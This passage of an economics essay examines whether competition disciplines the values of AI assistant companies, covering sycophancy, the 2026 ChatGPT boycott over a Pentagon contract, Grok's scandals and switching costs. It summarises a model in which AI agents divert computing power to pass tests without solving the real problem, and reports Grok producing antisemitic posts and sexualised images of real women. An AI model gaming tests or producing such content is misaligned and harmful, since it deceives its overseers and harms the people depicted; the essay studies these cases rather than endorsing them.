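When a person believes a false claim, a source that knows it is false will look better to her if it agrees, provided she never finds out. Once the chance that she finds out passes about a third, the source does better on average by telling her the truth. Rivals raise that chance by exposing false reports. If each rival independently has a 15% chance of exposing one, the chance that she finds out is 28% with two rivals and 39% with three, so it takes three rivals to make telling the truth the better choice.

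The models disagree about competition because they assume different readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro's reader feels cheated when she learns that a source misled her, so any rival that might expose the source is a threat to it. Mullainathan and Shleifer's reader wants a pleasant read, so she likes a rival's plain facts less than what she already has.

The same person can be both kinds of reader on different days. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within a minute that the assistant was wrong to praise it, so competition should reward an assistant that warns her. If she asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister, she may never find out whether the answer was good. An assistant's mistakes are also exposed less often than a newspaper's, because rivals can read a front page but not a private conversation. She can paste the answer into another assistant, but only if she wants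 a second opinion. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) distinguish competition between media firms from the hope that people reach the truth by hearing many views, and even in a market with six assistants, most people may hear from only one.

Companies may also pursue revenue that has little to do with what users want. *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes competition as "toxic" when firms profit from manipulating people. It cites an estimate by the UK competition authority that a firm earns around 70% less if it gives up advertising based on personal data while its competitors keep it. A company that wants to be candid might not be able to afford it.

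Inserra, who trusts the market to supply variety, could accept most of this but deny that it is a failure, because adults who want encouragement are entitled to buy it and nobody else is obviously in a better position to choose for them. This argument seems right for a user who knows she is being humoured, but it is much weaker for one who mistakes the encouragement for an honest opinion.

It would be useful to compare sycophancy across subjects. If Gentzkow and Shapiro are right, new rivals should reduce it most on subjects where users soon learn the truth. If sycophancy persisted even there, and users preferred it, that would favour Mullainathan and Shleifer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers a way to measure sycophancy. It counts the considerations in an answer that support or oppose the user's initial leaning, and applies the count to 54 further models from eight companies.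 Research on newspapers suggests another test. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that papers with a Republican slant sold better in areas with many registered Republicans, and that readers' politics explained slant better than owners' did, according to The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. A similar result for assistants would show that companies follow their users.

### Some value choices protect people who aren't customers

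Suppose an assistant refuses to write messages that pose as a bank. The refusal protects the people who would have received them, most of whom use another assistant or none. It inconveniences fraudsters and, occasionally, novelists and security trainers. If the company drops the rule, it might gain $10,000 a month in subscriptions while strangers lose $1 million. Customers would have no reason of their own to leave, so the strangers' losses would not reduce the company's revenue.

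A customer who receives a fraudulent message written with an AI assistant can't protect herself by leaving that assistant's company, because the fraudster keeps his account. Leaving can also reward permissive companies, because the users most likely to leave over a refusal are the ones it stops, and they need to find only one company that will allow what they want.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, that companies should design it with non-users in mind, and that its principles should come from fair deliberation in society at large. A market gives weight to people who can buy or refuse to buy, so on its own it leaves out many of the people whose claims should count on this view.

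In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter (2026) uses an economic model to show how a shared danger can weaken the discipline of prices. The model is about AI agents that divert their employers' computing power, not consumers choosing assistants, and nobody in it leaves one company for another.

Each firm in Pinter's model gives its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses some of it for useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the underlying problem. It values both the firm's profit and its score on that task. Price changes partly limit the diversion. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have fewer useful AI services and want fewer workers to go with them, so wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agent more reason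 to do useful work.

The shared risk works against this. The more capacity all the agents divert in total, the likelier a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. If q is the probability of the disaster and ρ is the fraction of output that survives it, firms can expect to keep a fraction

m = 1 − q + ρq

of their profits. Suppose half of output survives. When q rises from 10% to 40%, m falls from 95% to 80%. The agent's reward for useful work shrinks with it, but its score on the unauthorised task stays the same, because it can pass the test today whatever happens to the firm later. So it diverts more, which raises the risk again. The economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers imply a single outcome with little diversion, at least for now.

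Only part of this applies to assistants. In the model, no agent or investor considers how much it adds to the common risk. A company that weakens a safeguard is in a similar position when the harm falls on everybody, and so is a customer deciding whether to leave over it. The second half of the mechanism, in which danger makes good conduct less rewarding, depends on the agents' unusual goals and may have no counterpart among consumers.

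Customers can leave on other people's behalf, as some do when they pay more for fair-trade coffee. The calls to boycott ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract were partly an appeal to do this. Each person who leaves gives up a good assistant for a tiny effect on a stranger's safety, so the protest needs many people with strong feelings, and news coverage to tell them what the company did. Lawsuits and regulation can protect outsiders without such a protest, but when they change a company's behavior, the company isn't responding to customers leaving.

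The strongest evidence against this argument would be a company that reversed a policy harmful to outsiders after losing paying customers, with no lawsuit or new law to explain the change. It would support the argument if companies repeatedly matched a rival's weaker protections for outsiders but kept the protections their own users valued.

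## Whether people leave over values: the ChatGPT boycott of 2026 and the Grok scandals

In late February 2026, a protest movement tried to punish OpenAI for a military contract by persuading people to leave ChatGPT. Few of the value choices AI companies make will be as easy for users to notice, or to avoid by switching assistants. The contract was international news, and Anthropic had just turned down the same customer's terms, so anyone who objected knew of a capable assistant from a company that had chosen differently.

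### The contract and the boycott

Anthropic already supplied Claude to the Pentagon, including its classified networks, under contracts that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon now wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He argued that today's models are too unreliable for them, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to defence.

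Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to drop Claude, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. It had set a deadline of Friday 27 February. Anthropic replied that the latest contract language made "virtually no progress" on its two exceptions, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

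That Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, a label the government usually reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hours later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would supply the classified network instead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

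Altman said OpenAI's contract kept the limits Anthropic had wanted, but the contract extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) were looser. They allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and stopped the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI said it had other protections, since it would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters on them and involve security-cleared staff.

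A boycott campaign called QuitGPT had already started over a $25 million political donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the number of participants at 1.2 million. The post apparently predates OpenAI's contract, because its author was still waiting to see how Anthropic would answer the Pentagon. The campaign claimed 1.5 million participants by 2 March (Farrant 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*) and 2.5 million soon afterwards.

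According to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, the 2.5 million includes people who cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or only shared the news on social media, so it doesn't measure how many people left. The distinction got lost as the figure spread. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* gives 2.5 million both as the number who had pledged and as the number who had already left.

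On Monday 2 March, three days after announcing the contract, Altman announced an amendment. The new wording barred the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it extended the ban to personal data bought from commercial brokers. The original had mentioned only private information, which left location and browsing records from brokers available, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out. Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a further change to the contract. He conceded that the Friday announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

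### How many people left

In the most quoted figure, from Sensor Tower, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before, an increase of 295% (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Deletions stayed high into March. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) puts the peak in the week of 9–15 March, at about three times the average (200% above it).

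The share of users lost depends on how many people delete the app on a normal day, which neither analyst reports. If, to use invented figures, the app had 100 million American users and one in a thousand deleted it on a normal day, a 295% rise would mean 295,000 extra deletions in a day, or 0.3% of users. If deletions then stayed at three times the normal level from 28 February to 15 March, there would be 3.2 million extra deletions, about 3% of users. If only one user in ten thousand deleted the app on a normal day, the loss over the whole period would be about 0.3%.

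According to Lee's figures, one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose 775% on the Saturday, doubled on the Sunday, and rose another 480% on the Monday to just over 5,000. Working backwards gives about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. The 775% rise, which the Associated Press also reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, was therefore an increase of fewer than 400 reviews. Monday's total is more impressive than the 775% rise, though the percentage looks more dramatic in a headline.

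Deleting an app is also an imperfect sign of leaving. It doesn't cancel a subscription, and the person can keep using the service in a browser. Some of those who deleted ChatGPT had probably stopped using it months before and deleted the app in protest.

Daily use is a better measure. ChatGPT's daily users in America fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but people use assistants less at weekends, and Lee found that the total was only 2% lower than the previous week. She also reports that American visits to the website fell 17%, but that figure seems to come from comparing a Sunday with the Monday before, so the weekend could account for much of the fall. Worldwide, daily users of the app rose 3% on Monday 2 March.

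Over a longer period, the boycott is hard to see in ChatGPT's user totals. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in February, 50 million of them paying consumers, as Willison notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. If all 2.5 million of QuitGPT's participants had left for good, the company would have lost 0.3% of its users. If they had all been paying subscribers, it would have lost 5% of its paying consumers, a significant loss. The app passed a billion monthly users in May, according to Sensor Tower, and OpenAI's weekly total grew by about a third between February and late September.

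ChatGPT's American app did lose users, but the decline began before the contract became public. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from another analytics firm, puts ChatGPT's share of daily users among seven leading apps at 57% in August 2025 and 42% in February 2026. Its daily users had fallen for four months in a row. Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, gained the most.

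Apptopia's April edition can be used to estimate how each app's size changed in March. The whole market grew 5% that month, so multiplying each app's new share by 1.05 gives its size as a share of February's total market.

| US daily app users (February total for all seven apps = 100) | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 42 | 40.6 | −1.4 |
| Gemini | 25 | 26.3 | +1.3 |
| Grok | 15.3 | 14.2 | −1.1 |
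| Claude | 4 | 10.5 | +6.5 |

ChatGPT lost about 3% of its daily users in March. Even if they had all gone to Claude, they would make up only about a fifth of Claude's gain. The number who left could be higher, because newcomers may have replaced some of them, but most of Claude's new users must have come from somewhere else or kept using ChatGPT as well.

The typical new Claude user between January and May 2026 added it without giving up another assistant. In its June edition, Apptopia reported that multi-homing, the use of two or more competing services at once, was rising among both ChatGPT's and Claude's users. The share of ChatGPT's mobile users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% in January to 3.7% in May. The share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT was 58.3% in January and grew after that. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers. That is slightly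 overstated, because anyone who left ChatGPT completely would not appear in the overlap, and ChatGPT's daily users in the US had fallen 12% since the start of the year.

### Why Claude grew so fast

If a small share of a very large product's users try a much smaller competitor, the competitor's audience can grow substantially. In early March ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times Claude's, by Lee's figures, so 1% of ChatGPT's users trying Claude would have increased Claude's audience by 60%. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) put Claude's share of the worldwide mobile market at under 0.5% in December 2025. It also found that big launches had tended to bring new people to assistants, with little sign that companies were taking users from each other.

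Download counts have the same bias, because most Americans who wanted ChatGPT already had it on their phones, while almost anyone curious about Claude had to download it. Huang reports that Claude led in daily American downloads from 1 to 5 March, and that ChatGPT led every day after that until her report in June, though by less than before. The firms' estimates differ even for single days. Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT was still ahead on 1 March. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's downloads grew 51% on the Saturday, while Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) cites an estimate of 88% from the firm Appfigures.

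Claude also had other advantages. In February Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Claude rose from 42nd in Apple's App Store before the advertisements to the top ten afterwards, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* credits them with an 11% rise in daily users. Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on American advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. The company had also released a tool for importing an assistant's memory from a competitor, which made switching easier just when people wanted to do it.

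Two facts suggest that support for Anthropic against the government explained more of Claude's success than Apptopia judged in early March, when it gave most of the credit to better products and advertising. First, Lee reports that Claude climbed more than 20 places between 22 February and 28 February, when it reached number one, so on the 22nd it was outside the top 20 and the effect of the Super Bowl had apparently worn off. Second, Apptopia's later data for March showed Claude's American daily users up 167% in a month. An advertising campaign running since January doesn't easily explain a jump that large just as the dispute peaked.

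Card payments support a mixed explanation. Indagari, a data firm that tracks purchases by about 28 million American consumers, found that the number paying for Claude rose about 75% between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Sign-ups spiked in March, and growth continued afterward. But EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reported that new subscriptions rose most steeply from late January through February, and most of that period came before OpenAI signed the contract that prompted the boycott. The boycott can't have contributed to the growth before the signing, though Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which was already in the news, may have.

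The Indagari figures have limitations. EMARKETER reported in March that Claude's paid subscriptions had more than doubled in early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a 75% rise by May unless the two reports count different things. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* cautions that the sample can't show Claude's total number of customers and leaves out businesses and free users. A new payment to Anthropic also doesn't show that the same person stopped paying OpenAI.

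Some of what looks like approval may be the effect of publicity. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models temporarily, in a dispute over a way around their safeguards. The Next Web thought this episode had also helped Claude with consumers. Consumers learn little about surveillance or weapons from such a dispute, but it does put Claude's name in front of people who have never tried it.

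Taken together, the dispute probably caused most of the surge around 1 March and a much smaller part of Claude's growth over the year.

### What the pressure changed

OpenAI amended its contract within three days, long before cancelled subscriptions could have visibly affected its revenue. According to Axios, Altman himself approached the Pentagon after a backlash that also came from civil-liberties critics and people who had read the published extracts closely. Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google had also signed a protest, Townhall reported. An AI company can replace a lost subscriber more easily than a senior researcher, so the staff may have mattered more than the customers. But OpenAI could see uninstalls by the hour, and fear that users would keep leaving may have made it act sooner.

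People disagree about how much the amendment achieved. It closed the gap for data from brokers, at least on paper. OpenAI announced no change on autonomous weapons, the other half of Anthropic's objection, as RANE's *OpenAI to Amend Deal With Pentagon Amid Backlash* (2026) noted. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), former officials argued that the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the government describes as incidental. One of them, Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army and co-founder of a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the clause about intelligence agencies was in the contract. OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, told a critic that she had no obligation to share the full text. OpenAI did not release it, so customers who had left over the contract could not check whether the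 amendment met their objections.

Many users were evidently unsatisfied with the amendment, since uninstalls peaked a week or more after it. OpenAI made no second concession that week and kept the contract. By September the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

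Users could not change a contract through ChatGPT's settings, so leaving was the natural response. Their reason was also unusually clear, because the campaign and the reviews explained it. A company that makes its assistant slightly more flattering will rarely face such well-organised objectors.

The objectors may have been less clear about what they were moving to. Anthropic had been a Pentagon partner for some time, though Sensor Tower's analysts describe it as having declined to partner with the Pentagon. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude, and he offered to continue all of these on the existing terms. Someone who switched to avoid military AI altogether had misread the difference between the companies, and their switch would have sent Anthropic a misleading signal.

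Anthropic wasn't responding to departing customers when it refused; it gained users afterwards. This still counts towards market discipline if other companies learn that refusing can be profitable, but the refusal was also expensive. Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million. Replacing that amount in a single year would take about 830,000 new subscribers, each paying $20 a month for the full year. The supply chain designation also threatened its business with other military contractors. A federal judge blocked most of the government's measures in March and ruled the blacklisting illegal in August, but an appeals court left a separate designation in force. By September, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

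The same calculation applies in reverse to OpenAI. Losing 830,000 paying consumers for a year, fewer than 2% of those it had in February, would have cancelled out a $200 million contract. A boycott of that size is quite conceivable. Taking a public stand can also lose customers. In an Ipsos survey that EMARKETER cites, 56% of American consumers said they would be less likely to buy from a brand whose political position they disagreed with.

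### Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. It has produced worse public scandals than any other major assistant. On 8 July 2025, in replies to people on X, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company began deleting the posts the same day, withdrew that instruction and apologised later in the week. It had already started to act when a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's posts blocked and Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission. Nobody could yet have known whether users were leaving, so public outrage most likely prompted xAI's response.

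It is unclear whether users left Grok after the posts. Apptopia's figures begin in August 2025, when Grok had 12% of American daily app users, so there is no earlier level to compare. The April edition gives 8% for September, which could reflect a real fall or a revision of the data. A real fall may also have had another cause, since xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the posts, and this could have raised use temporarily. By February 2026, Grok's share was above 15%.

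The second scandal came in the middle of that rise. From late December 2025, people on X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or bikinis, and Grok often did. On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to make images through Grok's replies. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X, and on 14 January California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI. That same day X said it would stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers.

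Regulators seem to have been the main cause of the January changes. X said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, which fits a response to governments much better than a response to offended customers. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access only after X had promised further safeguards. App stores may have added to the pressure. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok. Removal would have cut off new downloads on most phones, but both apps stayed in the stores.

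Judging by usage of its app, a loss of users can't explain the changes to Grok. American users' average time in the app rose from under 14 minutes a day in August to nearly 22 in February, and the share who stopped using it fell by seven percentage points, to about 36%. Its share of daily users dropped from 15.3% to 13.5% in March, a loss of about 7% of its users after accounting for market growth, but this was two months after the scandal and in the same month as Claude's surge. Apptopia saw the drop as the possible start of a plateau. These figures cover only the Grok app, so they would not show whether people gave up X itself, where most of the images appeared.

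As with fraudulent messages, leaving could not protect the victims: a woman whose photograph a stranger had altered might never have used Grok.

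## How hard it is to change assistants

Trying a rival assistant is quick, but switching to it completely takes longer. A switching cost is whatever a customer loses in money, time, stored data or habit by changing provider. High switching costs would protect companies from losing users who dislike the values they chose for their assistants. For example, a user who is mildly annoyed by an assistant's flattery won't give up two years of stored conversations to avoid it.

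### What a user gives up

Price keeps almost nobody from changing assistants, since most consumer plans run month to month at around $20 and a customer who cancels loses at most a few weeks of use. Inattention is a bigger obstacle. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment-card records to study months in which customers received replacement cards and had to actively renew their subscriptions. Cancellations were much higher in those months, and the researchers estimate that inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenues on average. A customer who keeps paying for ChatGPT may therefore be satisfied with it, or may not have noticed the charge.

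Stored memory and files make an assistant harder to leave the longer someone has used it. After two years, it may have a record of their job, their allergies and how they like their emails to sound, and they can go back to the conversation in which they worked out their pension.

Learned habits are harder to measure. Webster (2026), in *The Battle for AI Isn't About Models. It's About Habits*, compares choosing an assistant to shopping on Amazon, where people now buy most things without looking elsewhere. A survey by Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gives this some support. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with another rated it 2.82. The researchers think this suggests that people anchor on whichever assistant they used first. But some people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped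 using it before the survey, which could also explain part of the gap.

Connected software also makes it harder to switch assistants. In early 2026 Google began linking Gemini to users' Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, suggests that such links may be what keeps customers. Businesses that switch have more to redo than individuals, including staff training.

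Some users are attached to an assistant's personality. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised within days to bring it back, but the company retired it for good in February 2026. This attachment is a weak form of loyalty to a company, because the company can destroy it with an update. But it makes leaving pointless for the most attached users, since no competitor offers GPT-4o.

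### What a user can take with her

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people download their past conversations as an archive, which they can search or give in part to another assistant to read. Anthropic released a memory import for Claude around the time of the boycott. To use it, a person gives her old assistant a prepared request to write out everything it remembers about her, then pastes the answer into Claude. Google added imports of memory and chat history to Gemini later in March. By then, according to Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?*, people were posting on social media what amounted to checklists for switching assistants.

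A user who changes assistants loses a good deal. The memory she transfers is the old assistant's summary, which can contain mistakes and omissions. She has to rebuild any custom assistants and scheduled tasks, and give the new assistant permission to read her calendar or inbox. She can't transfer the old assistant's personality, because it comes from the trained model, though she can describe the tone she liked and ask the new assistant to imitate it, with mixed results.

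### What card payments show

Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found in *Competition in Generative AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, that most new paying customers stop paying within a year. Few would leave if changing assistants were hard. The researchers used anonymised American credit and debit card records from January 2021 to April 2026, covering 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions. People often have several cards, so the data would miss subscriptions paid for with a card outside these records. The researchers kept only months with at least 20 transactions, to make it likelier that they were seeing each person's main card. This left 82 million consumers in the baseline sample, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

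In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI for an AI service. 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic, with some people paying more than one company. Consumers earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely as older people. Nearly all of those who paid had basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

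Annual retention, the share of customers still paying a year later, ranged from 20% to 45% across the four companies. Faisal's *Harvard Study* (2026) and Sina's *哈佛研究揭开AI付费真相* (2026) give more detailed figures from the paper.

| Still paying after | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% | about 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% | about 40% |
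| 12 months | 45% | about 30% | about 33% |

Google had the lowest retention of the four, despite its other products. Its links between Gemini and Gmail were only a few months old when the data ended, so they had little time to affect these figures. In the same card data, Netflix and Spotify kept roughly 70% of their subscribers for a year.

Most cancellations happen early. OpenAI lost 23% of new customers in their first month. Between the sixth month and the twelfth, it lost 18% of those who remained, or about 3% a month. At that rate, two-thirds of the customers left after twelve months would stay for another year, which is not far below Netflix's retention. The low annual retention figures therefore reflect many people who try a subscription and drop it, along with a smaller group who keep it.

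This pattern also explains why subscriptions can look sticky in other data. The bank PNC found that they last seven months on average and are "getting stickier", according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Going by the OpenAI column, the average new customer pays for a little over seven of the first twelve months, so PNC's average is compatible with losing more than half of new customers within a year. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed people who were already paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025, many of whom were probably past the early months. Six months later, 80.4% of those who didn't also pay for Claude were still subscribed, close to the 82% that the OpenAI column implies for established customers. YipitData warns that it may miss some cancellations, so the true figure could be lower.

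A cancelled subscription doesn't necessarily mean a lost user, because card records don't cover free use. Someone who cancels ChatGPT Plus but keeps using the free version has not changed assistants. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would go to a competitor, and the rest would stop using AI tools. The card data may also miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, so a customer who moved her payments there could look like one who left.

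### Substitutes and second subscriptions

Egan and colleagues also modeled customer demand to estimate how interchangeable customers consider the assistants. A person might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because she is keen on AI, or because each service is more useful to her when she has the other. A single month's records can't distinguish these explanations, but the researchers followed the same people over time, which allowed them to estimate each effect separately.

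According to the paper, people differ a lot in how much they value AI overall and much less in which company they prefer. Customers who value OpenAI's product tend to value Anthropic's too. Customers are also very sensitive to price. By the paper's estimate, a company that raised its price by 10%, such as by adding $2 to a $20 plan, would lose about 46% of its subscribers.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes customers can discipline companies by leaving. A customer who would cancel over $2 a month should also cancel over a value choice that bothers her as much, if she notices it. But the weak preferences for particular companies suggest that values may not drive many purchases. Somebody who chooses Claude because of Anthropic's stance on surveillance, or Grok because it refuses less, has a strong preference for one company. If many paying customers felt that way, the estimates should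 show it. Either most customers don't weigh values heavily when they pay, or the assistants' values don't differ enough to affect their choice. The purchase data can't separate these explanations, and an average could hide a small group who care intensely.

Many paying customers subscribed to more than one assistant, but fewer did as the products became more capable. A second subscription made sense when one assistant could search the web and the other couldn't, but it adds little once each does nearly everything. Apptopia found that using both the ChatGPT and Claude apps became more common in 2026, although its figures include free users. Both trends are possible if people pay for one assistant and use others for free.

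The survey by Awan and colleagues found far more people using more than one assistant. Of 170 people who gave complete answers in late 2025, 82.4% had used two or more assistants and 52.9% three or more. The question covered the previous six months, so someone who had switched from ChatGPT to Claude in that time would count as using two. The respondents were a convenience sample, recruited mainly from Reddit forums about technology and from professional networks. Four-fifths used an assistant almost every day, and half were software developers or students. The survey shows that switching is easy for enthusiasts, but it provides little evidence about casual users, such as someone who uses ChatGPT twice a week to plan meals.

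People who are concerned about an assistant's values can use a second one for some tasks instead of switching entirely. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a user, Womer, who books holidays with OpenAI's assistant but worries that advertising could influence its recommendations. To research products such as face masks, she uses Kagi, an ad-free search and AI service that she subscribes to. She still counts as one of OpenAI's weekly users. The company has lost only the questions on which she distrusts it, though those may be the ones advertisers would pay most to reach.

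Paying for two services may also be a step towards leaving one of them. In YipitData's panel, ChatGPT subscribers who also paid for Claude were less likely to remain after six months (72.5% compared with 80.4%). But most of them kept ChatGPT through those six months, which included the boycott.

### Needing an assistant and needing this one

People depend on assistants to very different degrees. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson used online choice experiments to estimate how much American adults would have to be paid to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The median rose from $3.40 in July 2025 to $11.40 in March 2026, and the mean rose from $98 to $124.50. A mean eleven times the median implies that a minority value chatbots far more than most people do. For example, if nine people in ten would accept $11.40, the tenth would have to want over $1,100 for the mean to reach $124.50.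 Frequency of use was the best predictor of a high valuation, followed by use at work and having a paid subscription.

These amounts are for losing every chatbot at once, so they don't measure how hard it is to switch from one to another. Suppose an accountant values a month of ChatGPT at $120 and a month of Claude, used instead, at $115. She would want $120 to give up chatbots altogether, but losing only ChatGPT would leave her worse off by just $5 a month plus the trouble of switching. Egan and colleagues' estimates suggest that many paying customers are in roughly her position.

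The low median also gives the typical user little reason to spend an evening comparing alternatives. If an assistant is worth $11.40 a month to her, making it more flattering can reduce its value to her by at most that much, and probably by much less.

### Why people switch

Frequent cancellation is good evidence that customers can leave, but most of what is known about their reasons suggests that they leave for a more capable assistant. Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases. According to Sina, when OpenAI or Anthropic launches a stronger model, the rate at which it wins customers from rivals or secures renewals rises by about 25% that month and 23% the next. People leaving over values would have no reason to wait for a release, unless they were waiting for a good enough alternative.

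The effect is modest. If 100 customers would have moved to a company in each of those two months anyway, a release brings 48 more in total. The other 200 moved for other reasons, which card records don't show. Many probably moved because of price, curiosity or a finished project, and some could have moved because of values.

Anthropic's share of consumers tripled between January and April 2026, after the release of Claude 4.6, but the boycott took place in the same months. Different card data in The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) show spending on Claude starting to rise around the end of 2025, before either event.

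Awan and colleagues asked people what had drawn them to each assistant. ChatGPT's users gave the most importance to its interface, and Claude's to how well it suited their work, closely followed by the quality of its answers. Grok's users, of whom there were only 26, ranked its policy on content and censorship first, at 3.69 out of 5. When 170 people described their biggest frustration with assistants, 22% mentioned invented facts, 15% censorship and 3% sycophancy. At least among enthusiasts, then, refusals influence which assistant people choose, while flattery has little effect.

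### Would data portability help?

Data portability, the ability to move one's data between companies in a usable form, could matter more for values than for capability, because people often have less to gain from a change in values. Suppose switching assistants takes a user four hours, which she values at $15 each, and she expects to keep the new one for a year. She would switch to a more capable assistant worth an extra $10 a month, because the $120 gain exceeds the $60 value of her time. A more candid one worth an extra $2 a month would gain her only $24, so she would stay. If an import tool cut the work to one hour, worth $15, she would switch for the candour alone.

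Import tools may help less in practice. They reduce the loss of stored memory, but they don't retrain habits, reconnect software or bring back a familiar personality. They also don't help a user who hasn't noticed that her assistant flatters her. People like Womer, who send only some questions to another assistant, hardly need them.

European law already gives people part of what they would need to change assistants. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can obtain the data she has provided to a company in a machine-readable form and pass them to another company. European regulators have interpreted this as covering what she typed and records of her activity, but not what the company has inferred about her. Her conversations should therefore be covered, but an assistant's private note that she worries about money may not be. The law also doesn't require the new company to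 use the data. A stronger rule could require companies to export memories in a common format that other assistants can read.

The retention figures suggest that import tools would mainly benefit long-standing customers. New customers already leave in large numbers and have little stored data to lose. Long-standing customers leave at about 3% a month, either because they like the product or because their stored history keeps them there. A company could test which by releasing an import tool in some countries before others. If stored history keeps people from leaving, departures from the company's rivals should rise in the countries with the tool, mostly among long-standing users. Anthropic's release of its import tool can't settle this because it coincided with the boycott.

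## What search engines show about defaults

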